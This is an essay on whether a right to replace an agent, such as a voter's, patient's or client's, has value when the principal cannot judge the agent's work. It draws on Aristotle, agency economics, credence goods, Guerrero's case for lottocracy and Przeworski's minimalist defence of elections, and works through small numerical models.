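# Whether a right to replace an agent means anything without the ability to evaluate it

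## What a right of replacement is and what judging an agent requires

A right of replacement is the power to remove someone who acts on one's behalf and put someone else in their place. Voters hold it over officials, shareholders over managers and patients over doctors. People who use an AI system also hold it if they can switch to another. Many people who hold the right cannot tell good work from bad. Most patients have not studied medicine, and few voters could say whether a city's budget was sound. Political philosophers have long disputed what the right is worth to such people, and economists have taken up the dispute more recently.

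Aristotle discussed an old version of this question in a chapter of *Politics* on who should rule. He considered the arrangement of Solon, the Athenian lawgiver, who let the people elect magistrates and call them to account but did not let them hold office singly. Aristotle defended this partly as prudent, because a state that shuts many poor men out of office "will necessarily be full of enemies". He then raised an objection. Only someone who could have done the healing can judge whether a doctor has healed well, so doctors should answer to doctors. The same seems to apply to elections, since choosing a geometrician rightly takes knowledge of geometry, and choosing a pilot rightly takes knowledge of steering. On this reasoning, the many should neither elect magistrates nor call them to account.

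Aristotle gave two answers. The first is that a crowd may judge as well as the experts even though each member judges worse, much as a feast to which many contribute can be better than a dinner one person pays for. The second is that the user is the best judge of what some arts produce. The master of a house judges it better than the builder, a pilot judges a rudder better than the carpenter, and a guest judges a dinner better than the cook. Aristotle offered both answers cautiously, writing that they "possibly" meet the objection "to a great extent", and he thought the claim about crowds plainly false of some crowds.

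Later positions start from Aristotle's example of the doctor or his example of the house. Some argue that the right is empty because, if only a doctor can judge a doctor, a patient's power to leave looks like a power to act at random. Those who want auditors or newspapers to do the judging accept the same premise, and Aristotle gives them some support, because he counted the educated person who has studied medicine among the competent judges of it. People who trust ordinary judgment start from the house, since the person who lives in it knows whether the roof leaks. The remark about enemies points to another defence of the right, which does not depend on anybody judging well.

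### The patient and the doctor

Economists call a person who acts for someone else the agent, and the person they act for the principal. In *Electoral Accountability and the Control of Politicians*, a chapter that dates from 1999, Fearon (2012) set two conditions for calling an agent accountable to a principal. The agent must be understood to have a duty to act on the principal's behalf, and the principal must have some power to punish or reward the agent for how they do so. When a patient with back pain goes to a doctor, the patient is the principal and the doctor is the agent. The patient can punish the doctor mainly by going elsewhere.

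Arrow (1984), in *The Economics of Agency*, called the relationship between doctor and patient a "notorious case" because it rests on the doctor knowing more than the patient. He also noted that doctors' fees do not depend on whether patients recover, although the theory suggests they should. When an agent's pay does not depend on results, the principal has to rely more on the threat of leaving.

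The patient cannot see whether the doctor studied the scan or only glanced at it. This is hidden action, and for Arrow it becomes a problem when the principal does not observe the action and the action affects the outcome without fully determining it. If the action alone determined the outcome, the patient could infer from lasting back pain that the doctor had been careless. But back pain often clears up untreated, and sometimes it persists whatever anyone does. Two decades earlier, in *Uncertainty and the Welfare Economics of Medical Care*, Arrow (1963) had traced the special economic problems of medicine to this sort of uncertainty, over who falls ill and whether treatment works.

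The patient also cannot see what kind of doctor this is. Hidden type includes both competence and intentions. A doctor may try hard but be poor at diagnosis, or be excellent at it but prefer the treatment that pays best. Aristotle, in *A Treatise on Government*, an older English version of the *Politics*, observed that a sick man who suspects his enemies of having won over his physician would rather look up the cure in a book. He thought officials were more dangerous, because physicians earn their money by curing people, while those who manage public affairs do many things out of hatred or favour.

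Arrow paired hidden action with a wider category, hidden information, which covers anything the agent has observed and the principal has not. This includes a doctor's diagnosis, so a patient may watch every step of an operation and still not know whether it was the right one.

Waldron (2014), in *Accountability*, objected to treating all this ignorance as the principal's own problem. An estate agent or a lawyer may not leave a client to find out what happened and try to understand it on her own. The agent owes her an account, in a form she can follow if at all possible, and Waldron held that rulers owe the people the same. This seems right as a claim about duties, and it somewhat weakens the complaint that voters are ignorant. It helps less with judging the agent, because the account comes from the person being judged, and a patient who cannot check a diagnosis will have trouble checking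 the explanation of it.

### What removal can do

Removal can serve three purposes. The first is sanctioning, where the threat of removal makes the present agent behave well. For example, a doctor reads a scan properly because careless doctors lose patients. The second is selection, which replaces a worse agent with a better one. The third is ending someone's hold on a position, whatever their record. A two-term limit on a presidency does this on a fixed date, without requiring anyone to assess the president.

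*Replacement and Reputation* (Kartik, Lipnowski and Pei, 2025) uses a model to show how much sanctioning and selection can differ. In each period, a voter looks at the incumbent's past performance and either keeps the incumbent or draws a new politician from a pool. Replacing the incumbent may itself lower the voter's payoff. The officeholder then works or shirks, and the voter cannot see which. A fixed share of the pool, π₀, are good types, who always work. The rest are opportunists, who like holding office and dislike effort. Each period produces a public signal, and the probability of each signal depends on whether the officeholder worked.

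When politicians are patient, effort is not burdensome and signals are precise, there is an equilibrium (a stable pattern of behaviour in which nobody gains by deviating) where the threat of removal keeps even opportunists working in every period. But the same conditions also allow equilibria in which shirking recurs forever. Long-run selection is guaranteed only when conditions are too poor for full discipline. In that case, every equilibrium has voters eventually removing each opportunist they draw and settling on a good politician, whom they keep permanently. Kartik and colleagues prove only that this happens eventually, so early voters could wait a long time.

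The result also assumes that the signals are informative, meaning that their distribution when the agent works differs from their distribution when the agent shirks. If the two distributions were the same, the voter could learn nothing from past performance. The signal gap, which is the probability that a good agent looks satisfactory minus the probability that a bad one does, measures the size of the difference. The case for calling the right empty depends on how large this gap is in practice.

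In this model, selecting good politicians and punishing poor performance mostly lead to the same vote, because a good politician is by definition one who works. Elsewhere the two aims can conflict, as the subtitle of Fearon's chapter, "Selecting Good Types versus Sanctioning Poor Performance", indicates. A voter who wants to punish a lazy but able mayor may find that the challenger would be even worse. If the voter considers only the future, the mayor stays, and a mayor who foresees this has less to fear.

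The right also takes several institutional forms, which differ in who starts the removal and who picks the successor.

| Form | What starts the removal | Who picks the successor |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | A petition by voters before the term ends, followed by a vote | Usually the voters, on the same ballot or at a later election; in some places an appointing body |
| Periodic election | The calendar | The voters, in the same act as the removal |
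| Dismissal | The principal, or a board on the principal's behalf, often at a time of its choosing | Usually whoever did the dismissing |
| Switching | A single patient, customer or user | That same person, from whatever is on offer |

These differences affect how much a principal needs to know. At an ordinary election, a voter cannot vote the incumbent out without backing somebody else, so the choice involves some comparison. California's ballot for recalling a governor has separate questions on removal and the successor, so a voter can answer the first with no view on the second. A patient who switches doctors needs nobody's consent, but the doctor keeps the other patients, so one departure is a mild sanction. When many principals share one agent, they have to agree before they can replace the agent. Waldron notes that he and his wife might disagree over whether to drop their estate agent,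 and he sees elections partly as a way to resolve such disagreements on a large scale.

Whether people can use the right at all is a separate matter. A petition may require more signatures than anyone could collect, a defeated president may refuse to leave, or a village may have only one doctor. The question here is what the right achieves for a person who cannot judge the agent, assuming that the removal takes effect and there is somebody to take over.

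### What the principal sees

A principal might observe three things: the agent's conduct, the outcome (such as whether a patient's back still hurts), and what another agent would have achieved with the same patient.

Evaluation in the full sense needs the last of these. Let Y_A be how the patient fares with the present doctor, and Y_B how the patient would have fared with an available alternative. To evaluate the doctor is to judge whether Y_A is larger or smaller than Y_B. Nobody experiences Y_B, so half of the comparison is missing in nearly every case, even when the patient is a doctor. Likewise, the householder in Aristotle's example knows that the roof leaks, but not whether another builder would have kept the rain out for the same money.

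Deciding to leave an agent requires somewhat less knowledge. It is enough to know whether the alternative can be expected to do better by more than the burden of changing. That expectation can come from averages over many cases, which a hospital may have but an individual back patient does not.

Voters can replace a government without being able to judge whether another would do better. In Britain's 2010 election, Labour lost ninety seats, and a coalition under David Cameron and Nick Clegg took office. In three of the next four years unemployment stood at or above its 2010 level, and then it fell by about a fifth, from 2.49 million in August 2013 to 1.97 million a year later. Voters can't tell from these figures what unemployment would have been under Labour. Democratic Audit's *Economic performance does not necessarily improve when under-performing governments are ejected* (2014), which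 gives the British numbers, also reports a comparison across countries and over time that found little sign that national economies improve because voters hold governments to account. This finding is a reason not to treat a bad outcome as proof that someone else would have done better. It doesn't prove that voters chose wrongly, because economies in trouble may stay in trouble for years under any government, and the ejected one might have done worse.

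The uses of removal require different amounts of information about the agent. Ending someone's hold on a position requires no observation. Sanctioning requires a measure that varies with the agent's effort, and a rough outcome may be enough, even if the principal has no idea how a rival would have performed. Selection requires the most, since it compares the agent with possible replacements. Saying that a principal "cannot evaluate" an agent therefore doesn't establish which uses of removal are lost.

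### Search, experience and credence goods

Economists sort goods by when, if ever, the buyer can judge them. Phillip Nelson introduced the scheme in 1970. Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter (2011), in *The Economics of Credence Goods*, use clothes as an example of a search good, which the buyer can judge by inspecting it before paying, and wine as an example of an experience good, which the buyer judges by consuming it. Darby and Karni (1973), in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, added credence goods, where the buyer cannot tell even afterwards whether the service was the one needed. Car repair is their standard example.

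The difficulty with credence goods is that the same expert makes the diagnosis and sells the cure. Customers accept this because they can't diagnose the fault themselves, and because it is cheaper for one garage to open the engine once than for two garages to open it separately. According to Chiu and Karni (2020), in *Competitive Equilibrium Fraud in Markets for Credence-Goods*, the customer can usually judge afterwards whether the service was sufficient to solve the problem but not whether it was necessary. *Credence Goods and Fraudulent Experts* gives the examples of a patient who feels as well after an unnecessary appendix operation as after a necessary one, and of new brake shoes that work just as well if the old ones had years left in them. Customers can also wrongly suspect a dentist of neglect when a wisdom tooth that was perfectly sound at the last check-up starts to ache.

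Some writers use "credence good" slightly differently, for products with a hidden history, such as tuna caught by dolphin-friendly methods. The buyer knows what she wants but cannot tell whether she got it. The sense that matters for judging agents is the one that applies to the doctor and the mechanic, whose customers do not know what they need.

Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006), in *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists*, distinguish three ways an expert can fail or cheat a customer. Undertreatment leaves the problem unsolved. Overtreatment solves it with more work than it required. Overcharging means billing for work the expert never did. The customer can detect only undertreatment from the outcome, for example when a car still won't start after a repair.

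In their garage example, a customer who sees more of the garage's conduct may still be cheated. Suppose the customer pays only if the car runs, and cannot see the repair. A dishonest garage then does the small job and bills for the large one, since doing the large one would cost it money. Now suppose the customer asks for the replaced parts to be put in the trunk. The garage can no longer bill for parts it didn't replace, but if the large repair is more profitable, it is tempted to replace an engine that only needed adjusting. A customer who could examine the old engine and tell that it was sound would be safe from both kinds of fraud.

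Whether something is a credence good therefore depends on the buyer as well as the service. A proposed operation may not be one for a patient with medical training. Dulleck and Kerschbamer cite a Swiss study in which the average person was a third more likely to undergo one of seven major operations than a doctor or a member of a doctor's family. Doctors' families may be healthier or warier of surgery, so knowledge may not explain the whole difference. Still, the result is roughly what Aristotle's objector would have predicted. The other patients were presumably also free to change surgeons, but that freedom did not bring their rate of surgery down to the doctors' level.

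The classification also helps explain why the two sides in Aristotle's discussion fail to answer each other. The house, the rudder and the dinner are experience goods, at least in the respects he had in mind, so the user is well placed to judge them. Medicine, the objector's example, is largely a credence good. Public office involves both kinds. Residents know whether the city collects the rubbish, but they may never find out whether the new flood barrier had to be that high.

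## The argument that the right is empty

If Alexander Guerrero is right, most of what a modern government does is more like the flood barrier than the rubbish collection. Guerrero, a philosopher at Rutgers University, argued in the article "Against Elections" (2014) and the book *Lottocracy* (2024) that legislators should be chosen by lottery instead of election. In the book, he proposes twenty legislatures, each made up of 450 randomly chosen citizens and responsible for one area of policy. He bases his case for lotteries on a case against elections, and the case against elections is also a developed argument that a right to replace an agent is worth little to people who cannot evaluate one. According to the article's abstract, which The Living Library reprints, the flaws of elections are too deep for changes to campaign finance or election law to make much difference.

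### Guerrero's premises

The first premise concerns what elections need to work. In a 2023 interview on UVA Law's *Free Range Podcast*, Alex Guerrero described elections as setting up a principal-agent problem, which voters are supposed to solve by knowing enough about officials to vote out the bad ones. In *The Promise and Peril of Single-Issue Legislatures*, he distinguishes plain accountability from meaningful accountability. Officials are accountable wherever voters can remove them through free, fair and competitive elections, but that accountability is meaningful only if voters also monitor what officials do and judge it on evidence. Guerrero thinks elected government has its supposed virtues only where accountability is meaningful.

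The second premise is that voters can neither monitor nor judge their representatives. Suppose a senator votes for a tariff. A voter may not know about the vote, which Guerrero calls conduct ignorance, or may not understand what tariffs do, which he calls issue ignorance. A voter who knows both may still not know whether the tariff was good for the country (broad evaluative ignorance) or for her own household (narrow evaluative ignorance). Guerrero holds that any of these four kinds of ignorance can defeat accountability. Even attentive people would find this example hard. A Boston Review essay on Guerrero's book suggests that most of the magazine's readers probably could not explain, without a specialist's help, how tariffs might affect the dollar's status as a reserve currency, or judge whether that effect would be good.

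Guerrero attributes this ignorance to weak incentives rather than stupidity. One vote almost never decides an election, so a voter who spent her weekends studying trade policy would gain very little from it. Many people don't know much simpler facts. Somin reports in *Democracy and Political Ignorance* that shortly before the 2014 American midterm elections, only 38 percent of Americans knew which party held the Senate, and no more than that knew which held the House. People who don't know which party is in charge will struggle to punish the right one.

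The third premise is that somebody else will take advantage. Guerrero calls officials captured when they use their office to advance the interests of the powerful at the expense of good or responsive policy. As the Boston Review essay explains, the powerful can promise officials lucrative jobs after they leave office. They can also use their control of the media to influence what voters hear. Some captured officials know whom they are harming. Guerrero thinks it may be more pernicious when officials sincerely come to believe in the policies that powerful backers want, perhaps after hearing only from experts those backers favour.

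Capture also affects who can replace an official. According to Equality by Lot's *Alexander Guerrero* (2014), a blog post on the original article, powerful interests ensure that the only viable candidates are people who will do what those interests want. Voters who remove one captured official then get another. In the UVA Law interview, Guerrero spoke of voters "blindly lashing out" and "cycling through people", none of whom may address the real problems.

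He considers whether voters could get by with less knowledge, by looking at results or following endorsements. He doubts both, because voters sometimes punish incumbents for things the incumbents did not cause, and because finding out which endorsers to trust can take almost as much work as studying the issue.

In *Lottocracy*, Guerrero also distinguishes political from moral accountability, and argues that political accountability alone is not very valuable. In a review of the book, also titled *Lottocracy*, Greene (2026) objects that political accountability often fosters moral accountability, and that people value it partly for this reason. Her objection is plausible where officials expect voters to notice what they do, but weaker in the situation Guerrero describes, where officials expect nobody to look.

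### The client's version

The argument also applies outside politics. A client who cannot recognise bad service cannot punish it. A customer whose garage replaced an engine that only needed adjusting is as likely to return as one who got an honest repair, so her freedom to go elsewhere gives the garage no reason to be honest about which repair the engine needs. She can tell whether the car starts, however, so the garage does have a reason to return it in working order. The argument is therefore strong for overtreatment and overcharging, and much weaker for undertreatment.

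For some services the better agent may even look worse. Two doctors might see patients with back pain that would clear up by itself in two months. One tells patients to wait, and the other operates. The first doctor's patients spend two months in pain wondering whether the doctor is any good, while the second doctor's patients recover and thank the surgeon. If dissatisfied patients leave, the doctor who gave the right advice loses more of them.

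### A model of the signal gap

A small model with invented numbers illustrates how much the right to replace an agent achieves at different levels of ignorance. A share p of the available agents is good, and the rest are bad. A good agent looks satisfactory to the principal with probability a, and a bad agent with probability b. The principal keeps an agent who looks satisfactory and replaces any other with a random draw from the same pool.

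After one round, there are two ways to end up with a good agent. The principal may have started with a good agent who looked satisfactory, which has probability pa. Or the principal may have replaced the agent and drawn a good one. The probability of replacing is p(1 − a) + (1 − p)(1 − b), and a replacement is good with probability p. Multiplying those two together, adding pa and simplifying gives:

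New share of good agents = p + p(1 − p)(a − b)

The change equals the signal gap, a − b, times p(1 − p), which is largest when half the agents are good. The table is for 100 principals with one agent each and p = 0.5, so 50 of the agents are good at the start.

| a | b | Signal gap | Agents replaced | Good agents afterwards | New share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 40 | 60 | 0.60 |
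| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 | 40 | 50 | 0.50 |
| 0.6 | 0.8 | −0.2 | 30 | 45 | 0.45 |

With a gap of 0.4, 10 good agents and 30 bad ones look unsatisfactory. Their principals replace all 40 and draw 20 of each kind, so the number of good agents rises by 10. With a gap of zero, the principals replace 20 good agents and 20 bad ones with 20 of each kind, so the number of good agents doesn't change. With a gap of −0.2, they replace 20 good agents and 10 bad ones with 15 of each kind, so the number of good agents falls by 5. The two doctors with back-pain patients would be an example of a negative gap.

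For choosing better agents, then, the right is useless when the gap is zero, harmful when it is negative and partly useful when it is positive. Even a principal who never made a mistake would reach only a 0.75 share of good agents in one round, because half of the replacements would be bad. Applying the same rule every round adds to the gain or loss, and the share of good agents approaches 0.75 with the first set of numbers and one third with the last. When the gap is positive, a principal who remembered earlier rounds could do better than this rule.

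A negative gap does harm only because the principal misreads it. A patient who knew that the better doctors tended to leave people complaining for two months could allow for that, and would then have useful information. When the gap is zero, the principal has no information to reinterpret.

The formula also separates two problems that Guerrero treats as one. Ignorance narrows the gap, while capture of the candidates lowers p. Suppose only one candidate in twenty is good and the gap is still 0.4. One round of replacement then raises the share of good agents from 0.05 to about 0.07. These voters judge fairly well, but they still mostly replace bad officials with other bad ones because so few candidates are good, and more information about incumbents would help them little.

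### The condition for effort

Sanctioning does not require agents to differ in type. Suppose they are all alike, and let a and b now stand for the chances of looking satisfactory with and without effort. Keeping the position is worth V to the agent, and effort costs c. An agent who works can expect aV − c, and an agent who shirks can expect bV. Effort therefore pays only if:

(a − b)V > c

If the gap is 0.4, the agent has to value the position more than two and a half times as much as avoiding the effort. If the gap is zero, no position is valuable enough. If the gap is negative, an agent who works makes the effort and is also more likely to lose the job.

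The same condition covers capture. If a trade group offers the agent a reward s for neglecting the principal, the agent gains from effort only if (a − b)V is greater than c + s. The smaller a − b is, the smaller the reward needed to make neglect worthwhile. But someone has to want to offer that reward, and the agent has to be willing to take it. An official who takes pride in the job may do it well even when nobody can tell, so Guerrero's step from failed accountability to capture holds only as a tendency.

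A small gap limits selection much more than it limits sanctioning. At a gap of 0.05, one round of replacement raises the share of good agents only from 0.5 to 0.5125. But an agent still has reason to make an effort if they value keeping the position more than twenty times as much as avoiding the effort. This may well be true of a national legislator with a fairly simple duty, such as turning up to vote.

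*Is Random Selection a Cure for the Ills of Electoral Representation?* (Landa and Pevnick 2020) defends elections against lotteries and states much the same condition in words. Voters tend to judge candidates by results such as the general state of the economy. An official with little influence over such results has weak incentives, because serving the public "will make little difference to their chances of retaining office". Landa and Pevnick's later draft chapter, *The Epistemic Appeal of Representative Democracy* (2022), compares this to the problem of motivating one member of a team when outsiders see only what the team produces. With the same voters, good service may therefore make a useful difference to the re-election chances of a mayor who runs the city but almost none to those of one legislator among several hundred. *Is Voter Competence Good for Voters?* (2023) more broadly criticizes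 scholars for concentrating on voters' abilities when results depend on how voters and politicians interact.

### When a switch costs too much

The analysis so far leaves out the cost of replacing an agent. In the first case in the table, 40 agents look unsatisfactory and 10 of them are good, so a principal who sees a bad result has a good agent with probability 0.25, while a random replacement is good with probability 0.5. Switching therefore gains, on average, a quarter of the difference in value between a good agent and a bad one.

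Suppose a good lawyer is worth $8,000 more to a client than a bad one, which makes switching worth $2,000. If a new lawyer would charge $3,000 to read the file, the client should stay, even though her lawyer is probably bad. A lawyer who knows about this fee has less reason to fear that she will leave. If she could tell for certain that her lawyer was bad, a random replacement would be worth $4,000 to her, which is more than the fee, and she should switch. Poor judgment can therefore make a switch not worth its price even when the gap is well above zero.

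### Does ignorance of policy mean a gap of zero?

The right is empty only if voters' ignorance brings the gap between the two probabilities to zero or very near it. Ignorance of policy does not do this by itself, because the probabilities are equal only if the principal's satisfaction is unrelated to how good the agent is. A voter who knows nothing about hydraulics is still more likely to be pleased with a mayor whose flood barrier held than with one whose barrier failed. Landa and Pevnick point out in their 2020 article that judging outcomes is much less demanding than judging the policies meant to produce them.

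If voters punish officials for bad luck, as Guerrero worries, we should expect a smaller gap. If half of all verdicts depended on luck alone, a gap of 0.4 would become 0.2, and one round of replacement would raise the share of good agents from 0.5 to 0.55 instead of 0.60. The right to replace an agent would then be less useful, but it would still have an effect.

A crowd of poorly informed voters may also judge better than any one of its members, as Aristotle suggested with his feast. The Condorcet jury theorem formalizes this idea. Suppose 10,001 people vote independently on whether to keep an official, and each has a 51 percent chance of voting to keep a good one and a 49 percent chance of voting to keep a bad one. Each voter's gap is only 0.02, but the majority will keep a good official about 98 percent of the time and a bad one about 2 percent of the time, a gap of roughly 0.95. Landa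 and Pevnick warn in their chapter that this result depends on voters being right more often than not, on average, and on their votes being independent. If a false story reverses each voter's odds, to 49 percent for a good official and 51 percent for a bad one, the electorate's gap becomes about −0.95. Guerrero's concern about who controls the news therefore matters more here than how much voters don't know.

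Some of what voters want to know is easy to find out. The Boston Review essay quotes Guerrero's description of a legislature that favors a bigger military and opposes environmental regulation, then reverses nearly everything when the other party takes over. A voter who cares mainly about such issues can learn a good deal from a party label. The passage also poses a problem for the claim about capture, since a change of party would change little if the same interests controlled both parties. Guerrero could answer that capture is worst on issues that neither party campaigns on.

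Officials may also behave as if voters knew more than they do. The political theorist Kevin Elliott holds that the threat of removal works to a significant degree even when it is uncertain. Saunders (2025), in *Voting, Representation, and Institutions*, is not persuaded, because learning about politics takes time and work, and politicians can reasonably expect voters to remain ignorant. Suppose an official sees one chance in ten that a scandal will make voters pay attention. She expects a gap of 0.8 if it does and zero otherwise, so she acts on a gap of 0.08. Under the effort condition, she then has reason to make the effort if she values keeping the position more than 12.5 times as much as avoiding the effort. Elliott is therefore right about an official who badly wants to stay and thinks the chance of exposure is real.

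Even some supporters of lotteries don't call the right empty. In *Lot and Democratic Representation*, Zakaras (2010) grants that the power to turn governing elites out of office makes them accountable "to some extent".

Guerrero's argument is much stronger about particular issues than about officials as a whole. He says in the UVA Law interview that elected officials are badly placed to do anything that makes life worse in the short term, such as imposing a gas tax, even if it helps later. On such issues the gap may well be negative, because an official who acts looks worse at the next election than one who does nothing. On obscure regulations it may be close to zero. Yet, as Landa and Pevnick also observe, a voter has only one vote for everything an official does. An official can earn that vote with good roads and safe streets, and then sell decisions that nobody is watching. The right would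 then be useful to the voter overall, but empty on the matters where organised interests have the most to gain.

Better knowledge would not always give voters more control. *Intermediate Conditions of Democratic Accountability* (Maloy, 2015) describes a 1986 model by the political scientist John Ferejohn in which voters judge incumbents by different standards. The incumbent can then play voters off against one another to improve the chances of re-election. Even if each voter could tell whether the incumbent had served her, the voters together would still have little control.

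### False reassurance

A right that achieved nothing could still do harm if people believed it protected them. A patient who knows she can change doctors may not bother to get a second opinion. A government may answer calls for an inspector by pointing to the next election. People who did not use the right may get the blame for what happened to them. Maloy writes that the idea of elections as a way for ordinary people to control elites has for generations provided "tremendous rhetorical and ideological leverage". Guerrero similarly thinks that under captured governments, expert hearings and agencies lend "a veneer of epistemic respectability" to decisions that serve the powerful.

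The model gives some support to this charge. Replacing agents tends to make principals happier whether or not the agents improve, so a principal who cannot evaluate an agent usually cannot evaluate her own record of replacing agents either. With a gap of 0.4, 60 of the 100 agents look satisfactory at first and an average of 64 do in the next round. With a gap of −0.2, the number that look satisfactory rises from 70 to 71, while the number of good agents falls from 50 to 45. Satisfaction rises even when the service gets worse because principals replace the agents who displeased them and keep those who pleased them. Counting dismissals would not help principals judge the result either, since they replace 40 agents both when the gap is 0.4 and when it is zero.

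Neither Maloy nor Guerrero measures whether people lower their guard because they hold the right. The right could instead give them a reason to pay attention. Lever (2023), in *Random Selection, Democracy and Citizen Expertise*, argues that citizens under Guerrero's lotteries would have even less reason to concern themselves with politics than they have now, since most of them would have no say in who governs. If she is right, taking away the vote would leave people knowing less about their officials. People who hold the right can still ask for other protections. Maloy notes that scholars who doubt elections often recommend watchdog agencies and courts to work alongside elections.

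## The reply that removal matters even when used blindly

Some defenders of elections accept much of what Guerrero says about voters. Bagg, in *The Power of the Multitude*, looks at attempts to show that voters are wise as a group and finds the critics of those attempts more convincing. He defends elections anyway, because of what they stop officials from doing. Karl Popper, William Riker and Adam Przeworski had already defended elections on similarly modest grounds. If they are right, the power to remove an agent may be worth having even for people who use it blindly, with a signal gap of zero because they are no more likely to remove a bad agent than a good one.

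### A right and its worth

Calling a right empty could mean that people don't really have it, or that it does them little good. In law, the first claim is false, because a legal power is an ability to change someone's legal position, and it works whether or not the holder uses it wisely. A man who leaves his house to a swindler has still made a valid will. A patient who leaves an excellent surgeon for a trivial reason has left him just as effectively as if she had a good reason. Similarly, Przeworski, in *Who Decides What Is Democratic?*, calls a regime democratic if people are free to choose and remove governments, without requiring that they choose well.

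John Rawls separated the two claims in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), where he held that poverty and ignorance reduce the worth of a person's liberty to them but don't take it away. On this view, Guerrero's voters would have a right to remove their senator, but it would be worth little to them. Rawls accepted that most liberties would be worth more to some people than to others, but he wanted political liberties to be worth roughly the same to everyone. Someone who follows Rawls therefore can't answer Guerrero just by pointing out that everybody has a vote.

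Still, knowledge is of little use here without the right. If a nurse tells a patient that her surgeon has a terrible record, the patient can leave that afternoon, but if the law ties her to that surgeon, she learns only that she is in danger. The right is therefore already valuable to anyone who might later learn something, but only because they may eventually be able to judge. To defend blind removal, one must show that it benefits people who never learn anything.

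### Can random removal make officials behave?

In *From the archives*, an article for *The Economist*, Popper (1988) proposed replacing the question of who should rule with the question of how people can get rid of bad rulers without bloodshed. His answer was dismissal by majority vote. He argued for it because he was certain that dictatorship is evil, though he doubted that democracy is good and did not claim that majorities are usually right.

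This defence still requires voters to have some ability to judge, because a procedure for getting rid of bad rulers has to remove bad rulers more often than good ones. Popper wanted election day to be a "Day of Judgment", and he thought that people who had lived under a government and "felt its repercussions" had some qualification to judge it. His claim is about outcomes, like Aristotle's claim about the person who lives in the house, and it is fairly modest. Voters might be unable to tell a good finance minister from a mediocre one, yet easily tell either from a ruler who causes a famine.

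Popper's opposition to proportional representation shows how much he relied on voters' judgment. He complained that coalitions make it unclear who is responsible, so voters treat a party's loss of 5 or 10 percent of the vote as a passing fluctuation instead of a verdict. He would have had no reason to object to this if he thought removal worked equally well when voters could not judge their government.

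Riker seems to have asked for less. In *Liberalism Against Populism* (1982), he worried less about voters' ignorance than about whether their votes can be combined into a meaningful collective choice. Suppose one voter ranks three candidates A, B, C, a second ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. In head-to-head votes, A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each by two votes to one. The winner then depends on the voting rule or the order of the votes, even if all three voters are perfectly informed. Riker concluded that elections cannot reveal a popular will, and that their purpose is only to let voters remove officials. He called the result an "intermittent, sometimes random, even perverse, popular veto", a phrase that DBx (2021), in *Quotation of the Day*, reprints from a book by John Mueller. Riker thought even such a veto might prevent tyranny and keep officials responsive.

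Mackie, in *Democracy Defended*, objects that Riker's kind of democracy requires only the random removal of officials. He adds in the chapter *Plebiscitarianism against democracy* (2009) that Riker can't justify even this without appealing to the popular will or public good that he rejects. The point about randomness is serious, because if effort doesn't change an official's chance of removal, no position is valuable enough to make the effort worthwhile. Random removal also makes the position less valuable. An official who has a 40 percent chance of losing each election, whatever they do, can expect to serve only two and a half terms. They may well decide to take bribes while they can.

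In *Can Populism Be Defended?*, Dowding (2006) answers that Riker called election results arbitrary, which is different from random. An arbitrary result may not reflect voters' true preferences, but it can still depend on how officials behaved. Good politicians will sometimes lose to bad ones, but the threat of removal will still restrain officials as long as the better ones are more likely to survive. Dowding expects this because voters can tell good politicians from bad ones and corrupt politicians will imitate good ones to win re-election.

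This is a reasonable defence of Riker, but it drops the assumption that removal is used blindly, since it needs a gap above zero. The gap can be small if officials badly want to stay in office. Riker's paradox is also less troubling for a recall than for an election with many candidates, because a vote on whether to keep the mayor has only two possible answers, so majority preferences cannot cycle.

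### Taking turns instead of fighting

In his 1999 essay *Minimalist Conception of Democracy*, Przeworski describes a benefit that remains even when the gap is zero. He imagines a coin toss deciding whether a government stays in office. He grants that such a government would have no electoral reason to behave well. But the losing side might still prefer waiting for the next toss to starting a war, and the winning side might prefer risking the next toss to provoking one. Przeworski credits Aristotle with the idea of political forces taking turns, and the idea also fits Aristotle's warning about a state full of enemies.

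As an illustration, suppose two parties divide a pie worth 1 each term. The party in office takes 0.7 and the other gets 0.3. Each party values a share next term at 90 percent of the same share this term, so getting the whole pie every term would be worth 10. Either party can go to war instead, with an even chance of winning the whole pie permanently. War is therefore worth 5, minus the losses from fighting.

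| How office changes hands | Value to the party now out of office | Cost of war needed to keep that party peaceful |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 3.0 | More than 2.0 |
| By a fair coin toss each term | 4.8 | More than 0.2 |
| By strict turns | 4.9 | More than 0.1 |

When office never changes hands, the losers will fight unless war would bring them very large losses. Deciding who holds office by coin toss makes peace the better choice for them even when the losses from war would be fairly small, although it rewards nobody for governing well. The party in office also prefers peace, since its expected value is 5.2 under the coin toss and 5.1 under strict turns.

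If the parties instead agreed once and for all on a division that reflected their strength, the agreement might not last. Przeworski argues that no agreement can cover every situation, so whoever makes the decisions it leaves open can use them to grow stronger and then break it. It is safer for the parties to write down what they can and let control over the rest change hands.

Przeworski also explains why people vote rather than toss a coin. A vote count shows each side how many people might resist it, and over what. He quotes Friedrich Engels's description of ballots as "paper stones". He admits that numbers are a poorer guide to who would win a war once professional armies do the fighting, but votes still reveal what people care about. A voter who backs her party no matter what it does supplies this information as well as one who studies its record.

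Mackie (2009), in *The Reception of Social Choice Theory by Democratic Theory*, doubts that arbitrary results would keep the peace. He is answering the political scientist Nicholas Miller, who argued that unstable majorities give losers hope. Mackie thinks a process that could produce any policy, including one that only a small extreme group wanted, would threaten stability as much as arbitrary authoritarian rule would. The coin toss has the same problem if the winner can do anything. If the party in office could take the whole pie, war would have to cost more than 0.5, instead of 0.2, to keep the losers peaceful. Random alternation therefore works best when a constitution limits what the winners can take.

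Przeworski reports some evidence that alternation matters. Democracies were more likely to fall when one party held over two-thirds of the seats in the legislature, and they were most stable when the head of government changed every two to five years. Causation could partly run the other way, since governments can only change regularly where losers already accept defeat. Income mattered much more than either factor. At the time of the essay, no democracy had fallen in a country with an income per person above $6,055 in 1985 dollars. Peaceful transfers of power are far from universal. Przeworski (2024), in *Democracy*, counted 555 elections and 320 coups through which power had changed hands since the Second World War.

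### Keeping officials from digging in

Bagg is more concerned with officials who make themselves impossible to remove. He makes his case by criticising two proposals for wiser government. The political theorist Daniel A. Bell favours a political meritocracy, in which a party hierarchy promotes leaders on merit, without competitive elections at the top. Bagg replies that political merit is so vague that the people in charge could promote their allies and call it merit. The philosopher Jason Brennan suggests restricting the vote to people who pass a test of competence or have enough education. Bagg answers that whoever sets the requirement can choose who votes. A party with a narrow majority could choose a requirement that suited its own supporters, win more seats, and then adjust the requirement again.

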